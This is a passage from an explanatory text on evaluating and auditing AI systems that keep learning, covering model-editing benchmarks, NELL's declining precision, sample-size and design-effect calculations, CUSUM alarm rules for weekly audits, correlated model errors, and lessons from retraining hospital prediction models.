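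The usual scoring also overstates how well models answer. It often feeds the model the correct answer token by token, then cuts the reply off at the correct answer's length. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let models answer normally instead. After 1,000 sequential edits, average success across the methods was about 9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B scored 92.5% under the usual scoring and 22.9% under theirs. Some edited models gave the right answer and then kept going, for example by repeating a name or adding a false detail.

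A system can appear stable because it has learned little. A method called GRACE kept 100% of Llama-3-8B's answers to unrelated questions, but the model gave the new answer for only 2.2% of the edited facts. Any claim that a system is stable over a long run should therefore include a measure of how much it learned.

General ability also needs to be tested after the full run of edits. Gu and colleagues tested it after 20,000 edits and found almost no change, but they did not repeat the test after two million.

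Finally, researchers supplied every edit in these experiments, so the model's own mistakes never came back as new input. The tests therefore leave out reproduction, the part of *g* that makes errors compound. They provide good evidence that a model can take in thousands of weight updates, and perhaps millions, without collapsing, but almost no evidence about whether false beliefs multiply when a system learns from its own answers.

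### Choosing the length and the checkpoints

The formula gives a simple rule for length. In a run of *T* cycles:

errors added in the second half ÷ errors added in the first half = (1 + *g*)^(*T*/2)

Over 60 cycles, the ratio of errors added in the second half of the run to errors added in the first half is 0.2, 1 and 4.3 for the three systems in the first table. A reasonable aim is a run long enough that, at the smallest growth rate that would be worrying, the second half adds twice as many errors as the first. That takes about 28 cycles if the rate is 5% per cycle, 70 if it is 2% and 140 if it is 1%. The 60-cycle test is long enough for growth rates of about 2.3% or more.

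The run should last at least as long as the system will operate between rebuilds. If the system has scheduled resets or clean-ups, the run should include several of them.

A test needs enough claims to expose failures caused by volume and enough cycles to expose failures caused by feedback. A method that fails after 100,000 edits fails because of volume, and a test with 200 claims per cycle would need 500 cycles to reach that point. Putting more claims in each cycle would reach it sooner, but it would not speed up feedback, because an error needs successive cycles to feed into later updates. A system that will face both risks needs a long run with ordinary cycles and a separate run with very large ones.

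The plan so far is to test the model on the reference set before the run and after every fifth cycle. This could miss an early peak like ETA's, so it is worth adding tests after cycles 1, 2 and 3.

As with Choi's six-monthly retraining, regular spacing could also make a system that does maintenance every five or ten cycles look better than it is, because every test would come just after maintenance. Two more tests at irregular points, perhaps after cycles 28 and 57, would show whether the system does worse between rounds of maintenance. The five extra sessions would require at most 5,500 answers per arm.

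The tester should fix the test's length in advance. Stopping when scores level off would favour systems that happen to be on a plateau, and stopping at the first alarming score would mistake some chance dips for collapses.

### How many questions and how many runs

Suppose the tester wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% in the clean arm to 88% in the planted arm, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the two arms answered different questions, the number needed for each would be:

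*n* = 7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,830

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the two error risks. If both arms answer the same questions, and 4% are right only in the clean arm and 2% only in the planted arm, the number is:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.06 − 0.02²) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,170

The reference set, with 1,100 questions, is nearly large enough by this calculation.

However, the calculation treats the questions as independent, and within one run they are not, because the same model answers all of them. If an unlucky order of documents or one bad update damages the model, hundreds of answers can change together. Asking another thousand questions measures that damage more precisely but does not show whether it would happen again in another run.

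Statisticians describe the loss of information with a design effect, the factor by which such dependence increases the variance of a result:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of questions per run and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same run. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 11, so the 1,000 answers give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. The standard error at 90% accuracy is 3.1 percentage points instead of 0.95. Chen and colleagues report a design effect of 3.75 for the random seeds in their note-store experiments.

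Answers to questions about the same fact also tend to change together. If a model absorbs the wrong date for the Velden Bridge, it may get all four neighbouring questions wrong. The tester should treat each planted falsehood and its neighbouring questions as one group when calculating uncertainty.

Guha Majumdar and Saha similarly calculated the uncertainty of TENT's average gain from 75 combinations of damage and severity rather than from 750,000 separate images, and got a range of 10.3 to 16.3 points. Treating each image as independent would have made the range far too narrow. Even 75 may overstate the number of independent results, because the five severities of each type of damage resemble each other and all the results come from one trained network.

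The tester has to repeat the whole test with new random seeds to find out how much results vary between runs. Each repeat should change the order of documents within cycles, the random choices in training and the selection of facts to falsify. Within each repeat, the clean and planted arms share a seed, so they form a matched pair.

Suppose the true gap between the arms varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 1,100 questions per run, chance differences between questions contribute about 0.74 points, for a combined standard deviation of about 1.7. Detecting an average gap of 2 points then takes about eight pairs. Increasing the number of questions to 11,000 per run reduces that only to seven. Three pairs would reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

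The value of 1.5 is an assumption, and a pilot with three or four pairs would give a rough estimate to replace it. Checkpoints within a run cannot replace repeated runs, because each score depends on the state left by earlier cycles. A sound approach is to calculate one growth rate for each pair and then compare the rates across pairs.

Detecting rare collapses requires even more runs. If a system collapses in 10% of runs, eight runs have a 43% chance of including no collapse. If eight runs include no collapse, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. An average would hide such collapses, as it hid the two outcomes in Chen and colleagues' note stores.

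### When a short run can predict a long one

Few teams can afford eight pairs of 60-cycle runs on a large model, so many will want to run a shorter test and extrapolate the curve. They can check whether this works by fitting the formula to, for example, the first 40 cycles of a run and comparing its predictions for cycles 41 to 60 with the results. If the predictions are wrong in several pairs, there is no good reason to trust a prediction for cycle 120.

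If it succeeds, extrapolation is defensible as long as the mix of claims, the share of the system's own output in its input, the search method and the maintenance schedule all stay the same. A growing note store can change these conditions even if nobody changes the software, because each search has more notes to choose from. A sensible limit is to forecast no further ahead than the run has already lasted, although no experiment described here establishes that limit.

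Changes inside the model are an uncertain predictor of later errors. Gupta and colleagues found that the edited weights grew with every edit, reaching more than ten times their original size after 10,000 edits with MEMIT, and that limiting this growth helped preserve general ability. In the image classifiers that Press and colleagues studied, the weights also grew, but they grew explosively only after accuracy had collapsed. Lim and colleagues used the concentration of predictions as a warning sign, and it was more closely linked to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.88 on CCC-Hard. To use shrinking belief margins or some other warning sign for a language model, a tester would first have to show in complete runs that it reliably appears before the errors.

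An early collapse is usually enough to reject a system, but a slow start is not, as the blended adapters showed on WikiBigEdit. A stable start is weak evidence in the system's favour unless the run was long enough to detect the rate of error growth that matters.

Any forecast should include the uncertainty in the growth rate. Suppose errors reach 6.0 points at cycle 60, and the repeated runs put *g* between −1% and +1%. The formula then gives between 9.3 and 16.9 points at cycle 120. The midpoint, zero growth, gives 12 points, but a team that planned for 12 could face nearly 5 points more.

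## Auditing a system that is already in use

In a long test, the tester knows which claims in the input stream are true and which are false. Once a system is in use, an auditor does not know this in advance and cannot rerun the same weeks without the false claims. Users also react to the system's answers, which changes its later inputs. The auditor can only check samples of what the system stores and outputs, and the results depend heavily on which samples are chosen.

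In January 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) to read the web. They evaluated it in two ways. One evaluation suggests that it got worse, and the other that it got better.

### NELL's first 67 days

NELL turned web pages into a database of simple beliefs, such as that Dan Fouts played in the NFL. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, started it with 123 categories, 55 relations, and 10 to 15 examples of each. Four programs proposed new beliefs based on the phrases around a name, lists and tables on web pages, the form of the words, and rules for inferring one belief from others. NELL accepted a belief if one program was more than 90% confident, or if several proposed it with less confidence. It then retrained the programs on the larger database. This early version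 never withdrew a belief.

NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs in 67 days. Carlson and colleagues had people check 100 random ones from each third of the run:

| Rounds | Beliefs accepted | Correct in sample | Standard error | Implied false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 3.0 points | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 4.5 points | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 5.0 points | 32,700 |

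The overall fall of 33 points is much too large to be chance. The size of the second drop is less certain because, with samples of 100, it could be anywhere from 1 to 27 points. The checkers accepted facts that had once been true, such as the name of a former coach, so stale beliefs did not cause the decline.

One of the errors began with a correct entry in NELL's database, which listed cookies as a baked good. The program that analyzed phrases found the word in sentences about web browsers and learned that "X are enabled in" indicates a baked good. It then proposed "persistent cookies", which are small files that websites store on a computer, as a baked good. The program that analyzed word forms had learned from the same database that phrases ending in "cookies" are probably baked goods, so it gave the proposal a high probability, and NELL accepted it.

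Carlson and colleagues named two causes for the decline. NELL extracted the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed more accurate programs to maintain the same precision. It also learned from its own errors, which led it to make more. The samples cannot show how much each cause contributed, because the facts and the programs changed at the same time. Running a frozen copy of the round 22 programs on the round 60 material would have helped separate the two causes. If the copy's precision had also been about 57%, harder facts would have been the likely explanation. Much higher precision would have suggested that learning had made the programs worse.

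Precision also differed greatly between subjects, which the overall figure doesn't show. Carlson and colleagues checked 14 categories and relations separately, and seven of them stayed above 90% in all three periods. Precision for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero, as casino spam produced entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The number of accepted card-game entries rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last. Weighted by the number of beliefs accepted, precision across the 14 fell from 92% to 59%, but only from 95% to 89% without card games. The other 164 categories and relations may have behaved differently, but an audit should report results by subject.

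### Twelve versions of NELL

In *Never-Ending Learning* (2018), Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues later tested how well NELL could read. They recreated 12 versions of it, dating from 2010 to November 2016, by retraining its programs on the database from each date. Each version ranked its 1,000 most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations. The team sampled 50 predictions from each list, including the top ten, and labelled about 11,000 beliefs by hand.

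Mean average precision, which is higher when correct predictions rank above wrong ones, rose over the six years. All the versions up to November 2014 read the web as it was in that month, so differences in the available text can't explain their improvement. The versions from 2015 and 2016 read the web as it was on their own dates, which makes the last part of the trend harder to interpret.

NELL improved with some human help. People flagged 85,088 incorrect beliefs during its first 802 rounds. The evaluation excluded predictions that had received feedback, but that feedback could still have improved NELL's other predictions.

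The two results do not conflict. The earliest version in the second evaluation came from round 166, well after the first evaluation ended. Even over the same period, a system could read better while the precision of its new beliefs fell. These invented figures show how:

| Version | Easy facts correct | Hard facts correct | Easy share of new beliefs | New beliefs correct | Correct on a fixed half-easy test |
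|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 40% | 90% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Late | 98% | 55% | 10% | 59.3% | 76.5% |

The later version is better at both easy and hard facts, but most of the facts it has left to find are hard. For example, Mitchell and colleagues describe how NELL began with emotions such as "gladness" and "loneliness" and later had to look for rare ones such as "cavilingness".

The precision of new beliefs shows how reliable the system's recent additions are, and a fixed test shows whether its reading has become more accurate. Neither measures the accuracy of the whole database, which for NELL was about 74% after the first 67 days. A rising average can also hide an error that is still spreading. NELL correctly learned that "quarterback" is a position in a sports team, but it also came to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", as sports positions.

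### A weekly audit

Suppose a system makes 10,000 writes a week, and each night the operator saves a snapshot of its notes or weights. The snapshot also includes the search index, software version and settings, because a different search method can produce different answers from the same notes.

Each week, the live system and the frozen copy answer the same reference questions. If both scores fall, the auditor should suspect the grader or an outdated answer key rather than the updates. Both systems can also answer a sample of real users' questions, and people then check the answers that differ. This finds errors efficiently but misses any that both systems make.

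The auditor also draws 200 of the week's new writes at random from the log. User complaints can't replace this sample, because people rarely complain about an error they believe. The checkers should not see how confident the system was. They also need sources that don't derive from its answers. Otherwise, someone checking the note that the Velden Bridge opened in 1913 might find the travel article the user based on that answer and mark the note as correct. Claims that nobody can verify need their own category, because counting them as true would hide errors about obscure subjects, where the system may be least reliable.

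Radiologists face a similar problem when AI reports chest X-rays without human review. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the scans that the AI called normal. It also warns against relying on reports of harm, because people typically underreport problems with medical devices.

A random sample of writes gives equal weight to a note that will never be used and one that affects a thousand answers. A second sample should therefore select notes in proportion to how often the search step retrieves them.

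Each report should give the accuracy of new and old beliefs separately, because a problem with the new ones could easily be missed in the overall figure. Suppose a store contains 500,000 beliefs, 97% of them correct, and the system adds 10,000 more this week, only 80% of them correct. The accuracy of the whole store falls only to 96.7%. The auditor should also recheck some older beliefs each month, because some will have gone stale.

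The auditor excludes the sealed part of the reference set from these weekly checks and uses it perhaps twice a year to find out whether the regular questions have leaked.

### An alarm rule for repeated checks

If 4% of new writes are normally false, a sample of 200 contains eight false ones on average. The operator might set the alarm to go off at 14 or more. A healthy system reaches 14 by chance in 3% of weeks, but over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%.

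Factories and hospitals deal with this problem by using control charts, which set the false-alarm rate in advance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend them for medical AI. One type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up evidence from successive checks. For this audit, a suitable rule is:

new score = old score + false writes in the sample − 12

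If the result is negative, the score becomes zero. The alarm sounds when it reaches 7. The 12 is halfway between the eight false writes expected normally and the 16 expected if the error rate doubles. Here is an invented run:

| Week | False writes in 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 (alarm) |

The simpler rule would have raised an alarm in week 2, although the next sample was normal. CUSUM raises an alarm only after several poor weeks or one very bad one.

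With these settings, a healthy system has about a 4% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the alarm comes after an average of 2.4 weeks. If it rises only to 6%, the average delay is about ten weeks. Detecting small changes sooner requires larger samples or a higher false-alarm rate.

The rule also depends on knowing the normal error rate. If that rate is really 5%, the chance of a false alarm in a year rises to about 60%, so the operator should estimate the normal rate from several thousand checked writes before relying on the alarm. Running several charts for different subjects also raises the chance of at least one false alarm.

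This rule works for new writes because each week's writes are a fresh sample, but it doesn't work for raw scores on a fixed set of questions, where the same wrong answer would count again each week. For those, the chart could track how many questions the live system starts to get wrong each week, minus the number the frozen copy starts to get wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Human checking is expensive, so it is tempting to use agreement between programs instead. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, showed that this can work without any labelled answers. Suppose three programs judge whether claims are true, each is right more often than not, and their errors are independent. If programs 1 and 2 have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, then:

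2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁) × (1 − 2*e*₂)

Three programs form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown error rates. For example, programs with error rates of 10%, 20% and 20% agree on 74%, 74% and 68% of claims. Solving the equations with only those agreement rates recovers the error rates exactly.

This calculation fails when the programs share errors. Suppose widely copied falsehoods now mislead all three programs on one claim in ten, and the programs judge the rest as accurately as before. Their true error rates rise to 19%, 28% and 28%. But because the programs agree more often, the estimated rates fall to 9%, 17% and 17%.

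Platanios and colleagues also developed a version that allows for some dependence between errors. Mitchell and colleagues report that on 15 of NELL's categories, the estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than 0.01 on average. But they caution that a system's beliefs can be consistent with one another and still wrong. In the "persistent cookies" case, two programs agreed because both had learned from the same database. Agreement would therefore be a particularly risky measure for a system whose parts keep learning from a shared store.

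Language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

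Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same problem in models used as judges. Ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes. Disagreement between models still helps people choose which claims to check first, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect. People must therefore also check some claims on which the models agree.

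### What hospitals have learned about updating

Hospitals use models to predict outcomes such as which patients will need a bed. These models don't store facts, but they provide useful evidence of what happens when developers retrain a model after release.

Retraining can help. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that never changed with nine retraining schedules, simulating five years of use with records from 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth. By 2024, the unchanged model's forecast of daily admissions was wrong by 10.6 beds on average, up from 2.7 in 2019. The model retrained weekly had an error of about 1.8 beds. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly over the five years and needed a quarter of the computing.

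The unchanged model's decline was much less obvious on the standard measure, AUROC, which fell only from 0.852 to 0.799. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen child who was admitted as higher risk than one who was sent home. The model still ranked patients fairly well but increasingly underestimated how many would need a bed. A factual audit could miss a similar problem if it checked only whether true answers ranked above false ones. The operator should also check whether about 80% of the claims that the system rates 80% likely are true.

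The staff in this simulation never saw the predictions, so the model could not influence the outcomes it later learned from. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a model whose predictions did affect outcomes. It predicted deaths in intensive care, and they assumed that 5% of its correct warnings led doctors to save the patient. The records then showed dangerous symptoms followed by survival. After one round of retraining on those records, the model's AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without this influence. It correctly rated 27% of survivors as low risk, instead of 44%.

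Colacci estimated a smaller effect of less than 2% per retraining in a model used in a Toronto hospital, but the effect added up over time. Retraining therefore seems much safer when the outcomes don't depend on the model, as Adam and colleagues' work on error feedback also suggests.

The amount of data used for retraining also matters. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining methods on weekly glucose records from 496 young people with diabetes. Retraining on all past data, or on a random sample of it, gave the best and most stable accuracy. Retraining on only the newest batch caused larger fluctuations and wider gaps between patient groups. Retraining sometimes did worse than not retraining at all. Like the two evaluations of NELL, the study tested each model on both the next batch of patients and a fixed group,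 to separate changes in difficulty from changes in the model.

Users' reactions to a model can also distort its measured accuracy, even when the model never changes. If a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the illness, the records make the warning look false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a model's true accuracy stayed constant while the chance that a patient received treatment rose by 16 percentage points. The measured share of ill patients that the model detected was then off by about 40%, and the measured share of its warnings that were correct was off by about 65%.

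Ansari and colleagues can correct for this if they know how well the treatment works, but estimating that requires assumptions nobody can fully test. Feng and colleagues note that withholding predictions from some randomly chosen patients would give an unbiased measure, though it raises ethical problems. A similar test of a factual system would give a few randomly chosen users answers from an earlier snapshot and compare how often they and other users submit corrections. This would be easier to justify for low-stakes facts, such as the age of a bridge, provided the snapshot isn't badly outdated.

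The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that harm patients even though their measured performance does not fall. A factual system has a similar problem when its errors reach the sources that checkers rely on.

Many US hospitals do not monitor their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of hospitals monitored them in 2024, and most of those had no way to continuously detect a decline in performance.

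### After an alarm

After an alarm, the operator should first stop the system's writes, which limits the damage and is easy to reverse. The system can keep answering questions while the operator queues new material. The auditor then checks several hundred more writes from the same weeks to find out whether the alarm is real. If it is, and it affects a high-risk subject such as drug doses, the system should not answer questions on that subject until the operator has restored a good version.

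*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause of a decline before changing the model. The alarm score gives a rough date for when the decline started. In the invented run, it was last at zero in week 3, so the trouble probably began in week 4. Testing the nightly snapshots on questions that the system now gets wrong can narrow down the date. A search that halves the period each time needs about five tests to find one bad night among 21.

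The log then shows which sources contributed the false writes, and the parent lists show which later writes might depend on them. If most of the false writes came from one website, the operator can remove the notes from that site and recheck their descendants without restoring the whole system. If the errors are in the weights, the operator can't remove them selectively and has to restore an earlier version and retrain it on the material that passed the check.

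Restoring a snapshot discards true claims along with false ones. Going back to the end of week 3 erases three weeks of learning, or 30,000 writes. If 8% of them were false, the operator removes 2,400 false claims and loses 27,600 true ones. The system returns to the old value of a toll that rose in week 5, and it loses the corrections that users made. Notes that users asked it to delete may also reappear, so the operator must reapply those deletions before the system answers anyone.

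*PRIME 2.0* recommends that, after the repair, the operator repeat every test the model passed before its first release. The operator can then replay the queued and discarded material in small batches, auditing each batch before replaying the next. Restoring the system does not change anything outside it. The travel article that gives the bridge's date as 1913 is still online, so the system can learn the same error again unless the operator blocks the article or adds a correction to the store.
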